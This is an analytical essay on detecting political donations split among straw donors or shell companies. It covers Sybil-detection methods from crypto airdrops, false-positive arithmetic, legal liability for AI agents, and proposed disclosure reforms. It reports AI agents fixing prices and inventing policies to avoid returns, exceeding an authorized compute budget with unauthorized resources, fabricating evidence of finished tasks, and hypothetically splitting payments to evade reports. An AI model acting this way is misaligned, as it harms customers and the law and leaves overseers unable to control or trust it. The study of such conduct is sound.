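*Compression-Based Behavioral Similarity for Open-World Sybil Discovery on Ethereum* (Bartnicki and Chudziak, 2026) points out that funding links become much less useful when an operator sends money through an exchange or another intermediary that handles many customers. On a public blockchain, this can make the money impossible to trace further. In the banking system, the intermediary keeps records of its customers, so an investigator with legal powers may be able to continue.

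### Similar software

Bartnicki and Chudziak tried to find Sybils without tracing money. Their method turns each account's history into a sequence of symbols that record, for each transaction, the time since the previous one, the structure of the computation and the function the account used. It then measures how much two sequences have in common by compressing them with gzip, an ordinary file-compression program.

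Let C(x) be the size of sequence x after compression, and C(xy) the size when the software joins x and y before compressing them. The distance between them is

distance = [C(xy) − the smaller of C(x) and C(y)] / the larger of C(x) and C(y)

Suppose gzip compresses two histories to 1,000 bytes each. If they follow the same script, gzip can reuse patterns from one to describe the other, and might compress the pair to 1,200 bytes, for a distance of 0.2. If they have little in common, the pair might take up 1,950 bytes, for a distance of 0.95.

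The researchers compared samples of 300 Sybils, 300 ordinary users and 300 arbitrage bots (programs that profit from price differences). They took the labels for the first two groups from an earlier airdrop and those for the bots from an analytics service. On average, about 75 percent of the ten accounts most similar to a Sybil were also Sybils, compared with 33 percent if chosen at random. When the method assigned each account to the class of its closest match, it was right about 70 percent of the time. A standard machine-learning model trained on labelled accounts was right about 80 percent of the time.

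Software also changes. When the researchers matched accounts' later behaviour against others' earlier behaviour, accuracy fell to 62 percent.

The researchers then disguised the Sybils by shifting the timing of some transactions, swapping the order of others and adding transactions that looked like an ordinary user's. Under the heaviest disguise, the compression method still recognized 98 percent of the Sybils, compared with 82 percent for the trained model. That is encouraging, but the researchers invented the disguises themselves. The test was also probably too easy, because both methods recognized every undisguised Sybil, far better than they did in the main comparison.

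Political payment records contain less of this information than a blockchain, which records every operation a program performs. An FEC entry shows little more than a date and an amount. A donation platform could learn more from how a visitor moves through its pages, and an AI provider could compare the instructions its customers send. Controllers can also have the software write each message differently, so matching text mainly helps catch careless controllers.

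### Payers with no other life

An account that exists only to make payments usually has a short and empty history. Operators of crypto Sybils tend to create addresses shortly before an event, collect the reward and abandon them. Some American political groups are also short-lived, and *Facebook Political Ads And Accountability* (2020) has a separate category for groups that registered with the FEC only for the 2018 election.

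A payer's short life is weak evidence on its own, because people often form a group to fight one campaign and then close it. The pattern is more suspicious when 50 companies appear in the same month, have no customers and make political payments before doing anything else. Their banks would see this much sooner than the public would.

A controller can hide this sign by opening companies years in advance and giving them ordinary business. This is expensive if the companies only pretend to trade, but a payer kept for several years can give repeatedly, which reduces the overhead on each hidden dollar. A patient organization might therefore keep its payers active to save money, which would also make them look more normal.

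### The same recipients

Payers with one controller must help some of the same people for the scheme to work, but many innocent donors also choose the same politicians. Bouton and colleagues found that small donors who give outside their own district favour nationally known politicians, such as Alexandria Ocasio-Cortez, or candidates running against leaders the other party dislikes. Giving to the same famous politician is therefore almost no evidence that donors share a controller.

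An organization that wants to influence its own regulators would probably have a more unusual list of recipients. It might support five little-known members of the committee that oversees it, from both parties and different states. Forty payers who all chose those five would be hard to explain, unless they worked in the industry the committee regulates.

The controller could disguise the list of recipients by adding other politicians, but that costs money. If each payer gives $200 to five useful recipients and $200 to five others, half of the spending is wasted. Varying the payment dates costs almost nothing.

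### Forty controlled donors among four million

Suppose 4 million people donate and one organization controls 40 of them. A test that catches 90 percent of controlled donors and wrongly flags 0.1 percent of innocent ones would find 36 of the 40, but it would also flag about 4,000 innocent people. Fewer than 1 percent of the flagged donors would be controlled, so an investigator would have to examine about 112 people for each controlled donor found.

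The Binance method would do worse. If it kept the same error rates among these donors, it would catch 37 of the 40 and wrongly flag about 30,000 others. Only about 0.1 percent of its flags would be correct, compared with 94 percent in the airdrop, entirely because 12 percent of the airdrop addresses were Sybils, while one donor in 100,000 is controlled here.

For half of its flags to be correct, the test in the example could wrongly flag only about one in 111,000 innocent donors. Combining signs can help reach that accuracy. If two tests had the error rates in the example and made their mistakes independently, about 32 controlled donors and only four innocent ones would be flagged by both.

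In practice, signs of a single controller are rarely independent. For example, a retired person's several monthly donations will produce regular dates, small amounts and many entries in the FEC's records. A second test that measures the same habit therefore removes few false positives.

### An 82-year-old with 12,000 gifts

Almost any test for automated giving would flag one retired lawyer and lobbyist in Santa Fe, New Mexico. The Los Angeles Times reported that he gave nearly $62,000 in more than 12,000 gifts during the 2024 election cycle, mostly $5 at a time. On some days he made more than 60 donations.

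His daughter, who can see his bank account, confirmed the payments. In 2019, the year his wife died, he made 18 contributions, and in 2020 he made nearly 1,400. Campaigns constantly sent him texts and emails, which he believed were personal, and he answered all of them. His daughter said he sometimes forgot that he had already given that day.

An 88-year-old woman in California gave $166,000 in at least 8,300 gifts, about half of it to Trump. She had received 125 texts asking for money by around noon on the day she spoke to a newspaper. She kept a paper copy of every transaction.

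The Los Angeles Times found more than 13,500 people who had averaged at least one donation a day and together gave over $227 million. They made up 0.2 percent of WinRed's donors but accounted for about a quarter of its transactions. A search for donors with implausibly many gifts would therefore find thousands of people like these, many of whom may need protection from aggressive fundraising more than investigation.

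Asking flagged donors whether they made the gifts doesn't always produce a reliable answer. Private investigators told The Center Square that some older people in Wisconsin denied donations listed under their names, which could indicate identity theft. But donors also forget recurring gifts. When the Fair Election Fund contacted small donors in 2024, it apparently used contact details from commercial databases, according to Mother Jones' *Dark Money Group Targets Democratic Donors*. The messages may have reached the wrong people, and clicking a box in an unexpected email is not sworn evidence. Bank records are a better check because they show whether money left the donor's account and whether somebody else had put it there.

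### Why groups are easier to judge than individuals

A single controlled donor may look ordinary, but forty are harder to disguise because they need a source of money and have to work towards the same result. LayerZero required bounty hunters to report at least 20 addresses at a time and explain how they had linked them, according to its *sybil report*. In another airdrop case, described in The Defiant's *LayerZero tells sybil farmers to out themselves or face airdrop exclusion*, accusers linked 21,877 wallets that traded a private token among themselves on a private exchange, though any one of them might have passed for an ordinary user's.

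*ZAPs* (2026), a proposal for distributing crypto rewards, describes a method that finds the account that first funded each wallet, groups wallets with a common funder and measures how uniformly each group behaves. This can expose coordinated wallets that would be missed if each wallet were tested separately.

For example, suppose investigators divide the 4 million donors into 100,000 groups of 40 by something relevant, such as a shared source of funds, and all 40 controlled donors fall into one group. The investigators examine a group only if the earlier test flags at least ten of its members. The test should flag about 36 members of the controlled group, compared with an average of about 0.04 in an innocent group. If false positives are independent within an innocent group, it will practically never have ten flagged members.

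But like-minded people don't behave independently. Bouton and colleagues found that a week of advertising by a Democratic candidate on Facebook and Instagram increased the number of small donors in a state by 6.6 times its average. These donors saw similar ads and gave to the same candidate within days of each other. In the public records, they could look much like 40 accounts following one instruction.

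If just one innocent group in 1,000 behaved this way, the investigator would still have 4,000 innocent people under suspicion, in about 100 groups. But there would be only 101 cases to examine, and one explanation could clear a whole group. For example, a campaign could produce the email it sent that morning, or a few bank records could show that the donors had paid from their own wages and pensions.

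Grouping donors by surface traits, such as the amount and date of a gift, works badly. Donors who gave $25 on the same evening probably answered the same appeal. Donors who each received $225 from one company the day before donating deserve much more attention, even if they gave different amounts to different politicians a week apart.

### Would many copies of one AI model look like one controller?

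Suppose 40 unrelated companies, each with its own owner and money, use the same AI model to manage their spending. They may write similar messages, react to the same news and choose similar payment dates. An investigator who relied on signs of shared software could mistake them for one organization.

LayerZero's rules came close to this mistake. Their examples of Sybil activity included using certain popular applications that helped people qualify for airdrops. Many separate people could use the same application, so this behavior doesn't show who controlled a wallet.

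The arbitrage bots in Bartnicki and Chudziak's study are a partial comparison, since they are automated but not part of the airdrop scheme. In one version of the test, a pair of Sybils was more similar than a pair of bots about 82 percent of the time. That suggests automation alone doesn't make accounts as similar as Sybils are. But the bots probably ran different programs, and copies of one AI model would have much more in common.

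Investigators could also make the reverse mistake, because a controller could run its payers on several different models to make them look unrelated. Software similarity can therefore help investigators decide where to look, but it is poor evidence of who controls the payers.

Records from the AI provider would be more useful because they could show whether the 40 agents belong to one customer, share private instructions or report to the same supervising agent. Separate customers with only the public model in common would have none of these links. These records may not exist if the controller runs a freely available model on its own computers.

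Payments to the same politicians may not show that one controller is behind them. If 40 companies in one industry each tell a copy of the same AI model to support friendly politicians, the copies could choose the same five people without communicating. The payments would then look coordinated even though they came from separate decisions with similar inputs.

An investigator could also watch what happens when some payers stop. Suppose 40 payers each give $200, for a total of $8,000, and banks then close the accounts of ten of them. If the payers are independent, the others have no reason to make up the difference, and the total should fall to about $6,000. A controller who still wants to deliver $8,000 must find new payers or raise the average gift from the remaining 30 to about $267, which would put at least some of them above the reporting threshold. The controller could avoid doing either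 by accepting the lower total.

Bank records would still provide the clearest evidence. Forty independent companies should each have their own customers, costs and owners, and each should pay for its own gifts. If one organization supplies the money or quietly repays it afterwards, differences in the companies' software, dates and wording are much weaker evidence that they are independent.

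## Who is legally responsible if software decides to split the payments?

A person who orders software to split payments is as responsible as one who splits them by hand. If nobody ordered or noticed the splitting, American prosecutors may have no one to convict. Structuring requires that someone intended to evade a report, and a criminal straw donor case requires that someone acted "knowingly and willfully". Civil penalties that don't depend on anyone's state of mind would be easier to apply, but they suit straw donations much better than structuring.

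### How much did a person decide?

If the owner of an AI-run company tells its software to pass $10,000 through 50 straw donors, the owner's purpose is the one that counts, because the owner chose the method. *The AI Criminal Mastermind* (Krook, 2026) describes an old English case in which a husband gave his wife a poisoned apple. She didn't know it was poisoned and gave it to their child, who died. The husband was guilty of murder because he had acted through an innocent person. The same principle would apply if the software hired people online to carry cash to banks, so the owner would be guilty even if the couriers were innocent because they didn't know the plan.

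Government officials used ChatGPT to identify humanities grants connected with diversity, which the government then cancelled. In May 2026 a federal judge in New York rejected the government's argument that ChatGPT was responsible for any viewpoint discrimination. The judge said the officials had "selected the AI tool, formulated the prompt" and defined the criterion, according to SDNY Blog's *"The Devil Made Me Do It" Defense Rejected*. This was a constitutional case, so it did not require proof of a guilty mind.

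Suppose the owner says only "keep us out of the reports", and the system works out that splitting payments would achieve this. In banking, the owner would have a weak defence, because they have already expressed the purpose that the structuring law forbids, and that law also covers anyone who causes a bank not to file a required report. In American campaign finance, the same instruction could be innocent, because a donor may lawfully stay below $200. Prosecutors would have to prove that the owner knew the system would use other people's names, or deliberately avoided finding out.

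Vague instructions of this kind may be common. The Max Planck Institute for Human Development's *Delegation to Artificial Intelligence can increase dishonest behavior* summarizes 13 studies with more than 8,000 participants. People cheated more when they could have an AI system do it, especially if they only had to set a broad goal. In the paper itself, Köbis, Rahwan and colleagues (2025) found that machines were far more likely than human agents to carry out fully unethical instructions. Software is less likely than a human bookkeeper to refuse or ask what the owner meant, so an owner may get split payments without ever explicitly asking for them.

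The hardest case is when nobody asked for the splitting or knew about it. Krook imagines a user who tells an agent to "make me lots of money" and later discovers that it has set up a pyramid scheme. The user didn't intend a crime and the developer didn't foresee one. The people the agent hired may not have understood what they were doing, and the agent isn't a legal person. By Krook's analysis, possibly nobody is liable. Mondaq's *Agentic AI and the Looming Problem of Criminal Scienter* gives a corporate example in which a hospital tells its billing agent to maximize receipts and obey the law, but the agent starts inflating bills. The hospital's staff were careless at worst, but health care fraud requires a person to act knowingly and willfully.

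Software could plausibly decide to split payments. Eugene Soltes and Harper Jung of Harvard Business School had 20 AI models run a simulated vending machine business, with instructions to maximize profit and no mention of ethics. Models invented company policies to avoid processing returns and agreed with competitors to fix prices. Soltes concluded that the misconduct "was not an accident", according to Harvard Gazette's *Single-minded pursuit of profit can get firms in trouble* (2026).

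Civil liability is unsettled too. After agents from OpenAI and Anthropic broke into other organizations' systems during tests in 2026, The Next Web reported that no settled rule made the developer liable for the damage. In Britain, a legal taskforce published a statement on liability for AI harms in July 2026. According to *Law at the Speed of AI* (2026), the statement left open how to treat agents that carry out many steps on their own.

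### How a company acquires a guilty mind

Under a rule called *respondeat superior*, American courts hold a company guilty of a crime if an employee commits it on the company's behalf while doing their job. The employee's actions and state of mind count as the company's. Some courts also pool knowledge, treating a company as knowing everything its employees know between them. The best-known example, the First Circuit's *United States v. Bank of New England, N.A.* (1987), concerned a customer who split his withdrawals.

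James McDonough, a regular customer at the bank's Prudential branch, withdrew large amounts of cash from corporate accounts several times a month. On 31 occasions between May 1983 and July 1984, he handed a single teller two to four checks at once. Each check was for less than $10,000, but together they always exceeded that amount, and the teller gave him all the cash at once. The bank reported none of these withdrawals until May 1985, shortly after it received a grand jury subpoena.

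Prosecutors charged McDonough, the bank and two former head tellers. McDonough and the tellers were cleared of every charge, but the jury convicted the bank on 31 counts of willfully failing to file reports.

The bank appealed, arguing that the law hadn't clearly required it to report several small checks. The appeals court disagreed. McDonough had received a single sum of cash each time, so the number of checks made no difference. It was harder to decide whether the bank had acted willfully.

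The trial judge had told the jury that the bank's knowledge was "the sum of the knowledge of all of the employees". If employees each knew only part of the reporting rule but together knew all of it, the bank counted as knowing the whole rule. To convict, the jury also had to find either that an employee had willfully failed to file a report or that the bank had shown "flagrant organizational indifference" to its duties. To judge indifference, jurors could consider whether the bank taught its staff the law, checked that they followed it and reacted to warnings.

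The bank objected that this allowed a jury to convict it merely for poor internal communication. The appeals court upheld the conviction in June 1987. It reasoned that large companies divide information among their employees and can't plead innocence on the grounds that no single employee had all of it.

There was also strong evidence against individual staff. A former teller testified that a head teller knew the withdrawals were reportable but once chose not to file because McDonough was "a good customer". Employees suspected that he was a bookmaker and was splitting his withdrawals to avoid reports. The jury also heard that the bank learned in August 1984 that investigators were looking into McDonough and that his transactions were reportable, but waited nine months to report them.

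That testimony suggests one employee knew everything that mattered, which makes the case a weaker precedent for pooled knowledge than it first appears. Another federal appeals court took a narrower view in 2009, in a racketeering case against tobacco companies. It held that corporate liability "depends on the wrongful intent of specific employees", as Mondaq's article notes. Pooling knowledge is also easier to justify than pooling intent, because employees can each know part of a fact, but it is hard to see how their innocent intentions could combine into a guilty one.

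### Do these rules reach software?

The rule about employees fits AI agents badly because, as *Operational Agency* (2026) points out, it assumes a guilty human whose intent can pass to the company. If there is no such person, prosecutors may charge whoever was closest to the event. After a fatal accident involving an Uber self-driving test car in 2018, prosecutors found no basis for charging the company and charged the safety driver instead. In an AI-run organization, the closest person might be whoever signed the forms for the bank accounts, even if that person had no say in the payments.

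The pooled-knowledge doctrine comes closer to covering AI agents. Suppose one AI agent funds 50 companies and another schedules their political gifts, while the only human employee knows just the total budget. Under the Boston judge's instruction, which covered only what employees know, the company would be treated as knowing only that total. It would be strange if replacing clerks with software reduced what a company legally knows. The appeals court's reason for pooling, that large organizations divide up information, applies equally to a group of AI agents.

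A court might not have to treat the agents as employees. *Law-Following AI* (O'Keefe, Ramakrishnan and colleagues, 2025) cites an older rule that a corporation has notice of what its records contain. Those records would normally include messages between its AI agents.

But this would establish only what the company knew, and structuring also requires the purpose of evading a report. Flagrant indifference was enough to convict a bank that had neglected its own duty to file reports, but an owner who doesn't care what the software does with the company's cash doesn't necessarily intend to evade a report. The Boston ruling therefore helps prosecutors more against a bank whose software fails to flag obvious splitting than against an organization whose software splits payments.

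### Making the company answer for its software

The simplest proposal is to treat an AI agent's acts as those of the company that uses it. Gervais and Nay (2026), in *The Phantom Agent*, point out that contract law already does this. A company must honour a deal its software makes, even if no employee reviewed it, because the company chose to use the software to make deals. The best argument for extending this approach beyond contracts is fairness. A company that would be guilty if its treasurer split the payments shouldn't escape liability by giving the treasurer's job to an AI agent. This approach also wouldn't require courts to treat AI systems as legal persons.

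However, contract law protects people who rely on a deal, whereas a criminal conviction assigns blame. It would be hard to justify convicting a company that had told its software to obey the law and had checked that it did. Attributing the software's actions to the company also doesn't make the people behind the company liable. Gervais and Nay note that some US states allow an AI system to run a limited liability company without continuous human oversight. If such a company owned almost nothing, fining it would achieve little unless whoever had funded it could also be held liable.

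### Liability without a guilty mind

Lawmakers could instead make whoever deploys an agent liable for failing to take reasonable care, or liable regardless of care (strict liability). Krook proposes strict liability for users where a risk is common knowledge, and crimes of intent for those who knowingly bypass an AI system's safeguards. The forum essay *We should push for no-fault liability for actions taken by AI* compares the deployer to a farmer who must pay for damage by his animals even if he did nothing wrong. Companies would have a reason to supervise their agents, and nobody would have to prove what a machine intended.

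Soltes considers holding managers responsible the most straightforward answer, but an AI agent loses much of its efficiency if a person must check every decision. Kolt (2026) doubts that incentives and monitoring will work well on agents that act very fast and make decisions people can't interpret. *Algorithmic Criminal Liability in Greenwashing* (2025) also observes that criminal law has traditionally resisted strict liability for fraud.

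Strict liability is a particularly poor fit for structuring, because without the purpose test the law would punish every shopkeeper who happened to take in $9,900 twice. Straw donations are different, because bank records can often show whose money it was, and a civil penalty doesn't require willfulness. The FEC would therefore have a plausible case against a company whose software used straw donors without being told to, but it would still have to persuade a court that the software's gifts counted as the company's.

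Under German law, the AfD incurred a charge of three times the value of the Weidel donations, and nobody had to establish who decided to split the money or prove that the party intended to hide anything. The charge falls on the recipient, which has money and officers who can ask questions, and it would work the same way if software had sent the transfers.

It deters only if detection is fairly likely. Suppose a party accepts an unlawful donation of X and has a probability p of being caught and paying 3X. Its expected gain is

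X − 3pX

This is positive whenever p is below one-third, so a party that cared only about money would take the donation. The charge also doesn't penalize the person or organization that split the donation. A campaign could hardly be expected to notice 250 ordinary-looking gifts of $40, so charging it three times their value would punish it for being deceived.

### Agents that refuse

O'Keefe and colleagues want lawmakers to require that AI agents in high-stakes settings, such as government, refuse illegal instructions. Human agents already have no duty to obey an unlawful order. The proposal would give AI agents legal duties without giving them rights. To avoid having to prove that an AI agent had a guilty mind, the law could treat it as breaking a rule if it did the forbidden act when a reasonable person with the same information and abilities would have expected the harm.

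An agent's refusal to arrange straw donations would prevent the offence rather than punish it afterwards, which matters if the organization has few assets and no employees who might object. In the Regensburg case, the developer needed his staff's cooperation, and they later became witnesses against him. An agent that refused would restore some of the protection lost when software replaces such staff.

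Whether developers can build such agents reliably is uncertain. *The Law-Following AI Framework* (Hernandez Delgado, 2025) examines the proposal's legal basis and technical feasibility. In Köbis and colleagues' experiments, explicit prohibitions made AI models less likely to cheat but usually didn't stop them completely. Even an agent that always obeyed the law could divide its owner's money into $200 gifts to 50 different committees, because no federal law forbids that.

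### What American regulators have said

The FEC doesn't appear to have addressed who the donor is when an AI agent decides to make a political contribution. The closest guidance is the FEC's *AO 2025-05* (2025), an advisory opinion about a company whose website lets subscribers make small monthly contributions. The commission concluded that these would not be contributions from the company or its owner. That makes sense when a subscriber chooses to give, but it doesn't settle who the donor is when software makes the choice. A separate FEC rule on AI, reproduced by the policy archive AGORA, concerns people who falsely claim to speak for a candidate or party.

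Federal prosecutors have so far treated AI mainly as something people misuse. In November 2026 the Justice Department announced a task force to coordinate AI cases, including cases of fraud by individuals and companies. Sidley's *DOJ Establishes Super Intelligence Task Force to Coordinate AI-Related Enforcement* quotes an official as saying that companies should "exercise vigorous internal controls so that SI technology behaves as intended" (SI is the administration's abbreviation for "super intelligence"). The memorandum creating the task force imposes no such duty, but a company that ignored the advice would look more indifferent if its software later broke the law.

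### What logs can prove about purpose

An AI-run organization may leave better evidence of purpose than a shopkeeper who deposits $9,900, because an AI agent's instructions, plans and messages are usually in writing, while the shopkeeper's reasons are in his head. O'Keefe and colleagues suggest that courts could treat information given to an agent as something the agent knew. They compare an agent's chain of thought, the text a model produces while working through a problem, to a person's written explanation of what they were doing and why.

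These records can contain explicit admissions. The law firm Akerman describes an agent, studied by the AI evaluator METR, that used up its authorized computing budget and found unauthorized resources online. Its reasoning included an acknowledgment that using them broke its instructions.

Courts have begun to use AI-generated records as evidence of people's motives. Sidley reports that a judge in a recent Delaware case had both the official minutes and AI transcripts of a company's board meetings, and cited the transcripts when assessing the directors' motives. A company might also have to keep its chat logs during an investigation. Krook cites a 2025 order in the New York Times's lawsuit against Microsoft as a precedent.

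However, a model's written reasoning doesn't always reflect how it reached its decision. O'Keefe and colleagues cite studies from 2023 that found this, and they advise caution about treating a log with no incriminating reasoning as proof of innocence. Newer models may differ, but the caution is still sensible because METR also found agents that fabricated evidence of having completed tasks. A log containing the sentence "these amounts will keep our name out of the report" is therefore much stronger evidence of evasion than a log with nothing incriminating is of innocence. An organization could also delete its logs or never keep any.

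Investigators could check a log by running the same agent again with one fact changed. If it gave $195 at a time when told the reporting threshold was $200, and $495 when told it was $500, the threshold was influencing the amounts. They would need the same version of the model, its original instructions, and many runs, since an agent may act differently each time.

Investigators would need to know who wrote the software's instructions, whether anyone read its logs and what they did next, because even a reliable log of the software's reasoning wouldn't show what its owner intended. The Bank of New England's long delay after August 1984 helped prosecutors argue that its earlier failures were not accidental. Similarly, an owner who learns that an agent is using straw donors and lets it continue can no longer claim that nobody knew.

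## Which rule changes would make splitting harder, and what would they cost?

Adding together the payments of companies that share a controller would be the most useful change, because software can run extra companies far more cheaply than it can recruit people. Several changes would force a spender who finds enough people willing to lie about whose money they are giving to leave more evidence, but no rule would stop that spender. Many of these changes rely on the FEC, which hasn't had enough members to open an investigation since May 2025.

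| Change | Splitting it would hinder | Who does the work | Who bears the burden |
|---|---|---|---|
| An offence of political structuring | Any kind, if investigators can prove its purpose | Investigators and courts | Donors who stay under a threshold for privacy |
| Adding payers together by controller | Across companies | Companies, which must declare their controllers | Corporate groups whose parts act independently |
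| Confidential reports of small gifts | Across recipients, and across people if someone studies the data | Committees and the regulator | Small donors, if the data leak |
| Platform reports of suspicious patterns | Across many online donors | Donation platforms | Donors with unusual habits |
| Card and identity checks | Across stolen or invented identities | Platforms and campaign treasurers | Americans abroad |
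| Unpredictable reviews | Across very many payers | The regulator | Innocent donors picked for review |
| Identifiers for AI agents | Across accounts run by declared software | Payment companies and AI providers | People who let software pay for them |

### An offence of political structuring

Arizona already has such an offence. Arizona Legislature's *16-975. Structured transactions prohibited* forbids structuring a contribution, expenditure or other transaction to evade the state's disclosure rules for campaign media spending, or helping someone else do so. The civil penalty is one to three times the amount involved, according to Counsel Stack's *Penalties; separate account; use of monies; surcharge* (2026).

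A federal version could cover the ten companies with one controller that each spend $9,000 on television ads. It would also deter splitting where high thresholds make it cheap. If the threshold is $10,000 and each payer costs $100, splitting adds only 1 percent to the sum. A penalty of three times the sum, with a 10 percent chance of being caught, would add an expected 30 percent.

The difficulty is again proving purpose. Under *Arizona Regulations § R2-20-813 Transactions and Structuring* (2023), officials must provide evidence that the person "acted willfully", the standard that Congress removed from banking law after the Ratzlaf case. That requirement protects a donor who gives $150 to each of two committees to keep her politics from her neighbours, but it might also protect an AI-run organization whose owner never asked for the splitting.

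Dropping the willfulness requirement would make the law easier to enforce, but officials who infer purpose from a payment pattern can penalize innocent people, as the seizures from small businesses showed. Congress could reduce that risk by covering only large totals, such as $10,000 a year, and by allowing fines but not seizures before a hearing.

### Counting companies by controller

Congress could extend the affiliation rule, which now applies to contribution limits, to reporting thresholds. The ten companies' ads would then count as $90,000 of spending by one group, far above the $10,000 threshold, and opening more companies would not help the controller avoid reporting.

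Recipients can't see who controls a company, so each company would have to declare its controller when it donates or buys an ad. A dishonest controller would need a false declaration from every company, and investigators could compare those declarations with banks' ownership records. To lie convincingly, the controller would have to name a different supposed owner for each company.

Honest corporate groups would bear most of the burden. If a hospital chain had 40 separately managed subsidiaries, each would have to check what the other 39 had spent before buying a radio ad. Exempting companies that spend less than $1,000 would spare these groups most of that work, but someone who controlled about 90 companies could then hide $90,000 by splitting it among them.

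This change becomes more important if Congress closes the easier route through nonprofits. As Vandewalker describes the proposed DISCLOSE Act, an organization that spends $10,000 or more on certain campaign activities would have to name everyone who gave at least $10,000 towards them. Anyone who wanted to hide the source of a sum like the one that passed through Alaska Headwaters would then have to split it. Splitting costs little at that threshold, so the bill could make splitting more attractive unless it also treated payers with the same controller as one.

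### Who should see small gifts?

The $200 threshold is disputed because lowering it would reduce how much large spenders can hide through each payer, but would also make more small donors' politics public. The Brennan Center's June 2026 proposal is intended to avoid this tradeoff by giving the public less information about small donors and the regulator more.

Committees would publicly name only donors whose gifts pass a threshold between $800 and $1,000, which would rise with inflation. The same threshold would apply to gifts through ActBlue and WinRed. Public entries would still show a donor's name, city, state, ZIP code, occupation and employer, but not a street address.

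Committees would keep sending the FEC full addresses and a confidential list of smaller gifts, which could start at $200 or cover every gift. Vandewalker wants the FEC to see gifts below the public threshold so that it can enforce contribution limits. For example, a donor who gave $900 and later $3,000 to the same committee would exceed the $3,500 limit, and the FEC would need to know about the $900 to catch the violation.

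Researchers could also use the confidential data if they certified that they wouldn't publish anything that identified a donor, and data agreements could require them to report breaches. Vandewalker suggests that Congress consider tougher penalties for officials who misuse donor information, such as an official who punishes an employee for a political gift.

For someone hiding from the public, the proposal would cut the cost of splitting to a quarter or a fifth of what it is now. Hiding $1 million would take 1,250 payers at an $800 threshold, or 1,000 at $1,000, compared with 5,000 now. If each payer cost $100, the overhead would fall from 50 percent of the amount hidden to 12.5 or 10 percent. The saving would be larger for online gifts, because even a $5 gift made online is now disclosed publicly.

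Splitting would be harder to hide from the FEC, especially if the confidential list covered every gift. The FEC could see one payer giving $200 to each of 50 committees, or 1,250 new donors choosing the same five politicians. It would still see only the names of straw donors, though, and would have to trace their money. Journalists and watchdog groups, who now do much of the searching, would no longer see most of the small gifts. Researchers could look for suspicious groups, but Congress should make clear that their confidentiality agreements allow them to report what they find to investigators.

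Republicans on the House Administration Committee have proposed nearly the opposite. Their bill, U.S. Congress' *Campaign Finance Transparency Act* (2026), would require political committees to report every donation regardless of amount, according to Traders Union's *House Administration Committee advances election finance transparency, security bills*. The House committee approved it 11 to 0 in May 2026 and sent it to the full House in July, according to wtfvote.us' *Campaign Finance Transparency Act* (2026). The bill will lapse unless Congress passes it before the next Congress begins in January.

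If those reports were public, splitting would no longer hide payers' names, and investigators outside government could search every gift. But publishing them would also reveal the names of millions of people who gave a few dollars by check. Confidential reports would give the FEC the same information without exposing those names to the public, though only the FEC could act on it.

### Does naming small donors put them off?

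Research gives conflicting answers. La Raja's survey experiment suggested that publicity reduces giving, but his comparison of real donations did not clearly confirm it.

*In the Shadows of Sunlight* (Wood and Spencer, 2016) studied donors in state elections between 2000 and 2008. It compared states that made contributions more visible with states that didn't, and estimated that greater visibility stopped, on average, fewer than one donor per candidate from giving again. It found no larger effect among small donors or people with unusual political views.

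Both studies may be right. La Raja's participants read a warning just before choosing an amount, while many real donors probably don't know when a state changes its disclosure rules. Wood and Spencer also followed people who had already given, so their result is weaker evidence about people who had never given because their donations would be public.

Publishing donors' details can harm them even if it deters few people from giving. A donor who doesn't know that her address is online won't give less because of it, but a stalker can still find her. Under the current exemption, donors can ask the FEC to withhold their details if they can show a reasonable probability of threats or harassment, but as Vandewalker notes, many won't know they are at risk until someone has their address.

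### What the Constitution allows

Disclosure rules are generally constitutional in the United States, but three Supreme Court decisions limit how far lawmakers can go.

In *NAACP v. Alabama* (1958), the Supreme Court unanimously held that the NAACP, the country's leading Black civil rights organization, could refuse the state's demand for its membership list, because forced disclosure would discourage people from joining. The NAACP had shown that members whose names became public had lost jobs and faced threats of violence.

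*Buckley v. Valeo* (1976) upheld rules requiring the disclosure of campaign donors. The Court accepted that disclosure informs voters, deters corruption and helps officials enforce contribution limits. It deferred to Congress's choice of threshold unless that choice was "wholly without rationality". A small party could win an exemption by showing a reasonable probability that disclosure would expose its donors to threats, harassment or reprisals.

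Committees at the time had to keep records of gifts above $10 but had to publicly name only donors who gave more than $100. The Court approved the $10 rule partly because it made it harder to combine secret gifts into a total above $100. That reasoning supports keeping records to catch splitting. But the justices did not decide whether the government could publish gifts between $10 and $100, so a law requiring publication of every $5 check would go beyond what they approved.

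*Americans for Prosperity Foundation v. Bonta* (2021) is the most serious obstacle to confidential reporting. California required charities to give its attorney general lists of their major donors, and promised to keep the lists private. The Supreme Court struck down the requirement by six votes to three. It held that disclosure can discourage people from giving even if only the government sees their names, and that a state must tailor such a demand narrowly to its purpose. California had collected lists from tens of thousands of charities, hardly used them to start investigations, and accidentally posted nearly 2,000 of them on its website.

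Confidential reports to the FEC are easier to justify, because they concern election money and help enforce contribution limits. But the government would have a weaker case for collecting millions of small donors' names if no one had the power to investigate them.

The FEC would also need more secure systems before Congress gave it a confidential list of every political donor. The FEC Office of the Inspector General's *Management and Performance Challenges Facing the FEC for FY 2026* (2025) reports that an outside audit found the commission's controls didn't reduce the risk of a breach to an acceptable level, partly because of old computer systems. Days before the November 2026 elections, a suspected hack disrupted the commission's electronic filing system.

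### Card and identity checks

The U.S. House passed the *Secure Handling of Internet Electronic Donations Act*, known as the SHIELD Act, in December 2024, but the Senate never took it up. The bill would have required online donors to enter the security code on their credit or debit card. Donors with foreign mailing addresses would have had to prove that they were American citizens, nationals or permanent residents. A treasurer who couldn't confirm that a gift met these rules would have had to refund it within 30 days.

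Security codes can stop a thief who has only a stolen card number, but they would not have stopped the Regensburg developer, whose employees could have entered the codes from their own cards. A company controlled by an AI agent could get around the codes in the same way. The 2026 bill would also require the name on the card to match the donor's, which would catch one person using the same card under 50 names but not 50 willing people using their own cards.

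The SHIELD Act's ban on gift cards may also miss prepaid Visa cards, which are much more useful on a donation site than a clothing store's gift card. The ban covers gift certificates and "store gift cards" as a consumer law defines them, and that law puts general-use prepaid cards in a separate category. Another clause in the bill, which would forbid knowingly helping someone give in another person's name, might be more useful against splitting.

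These checks would cost platforms little, because the largest one already performs most of them. In its response to the 2026 bill, ActBlue said it already requires security codes, checks billing ZIP codes and names, and bans gift cards and non-reloadable prepaid cards. It has gone further by rejecting any gift with a foreign mailing address, internet address or card. That excludes Americans abroad who may lawfully donate, so the SHIELD Act's document check would be fairer to them.

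### Reports from donation platforms

Congress could require platforms to report suspicious patterns confidentially, as banks do. This would help most where one person controls many apparent donors and reuses cards or internet connections. Banks would still have to supply evidence of who funded each donor.

The staffing cost looks manageable. Reviewing the roughly 4,000 innocent people flagged in the earlier example would take 2,000 hours at half an hour each, or about a year's work for one employee. With the Binance study's higher error rate, the work would take seven or eight employees.

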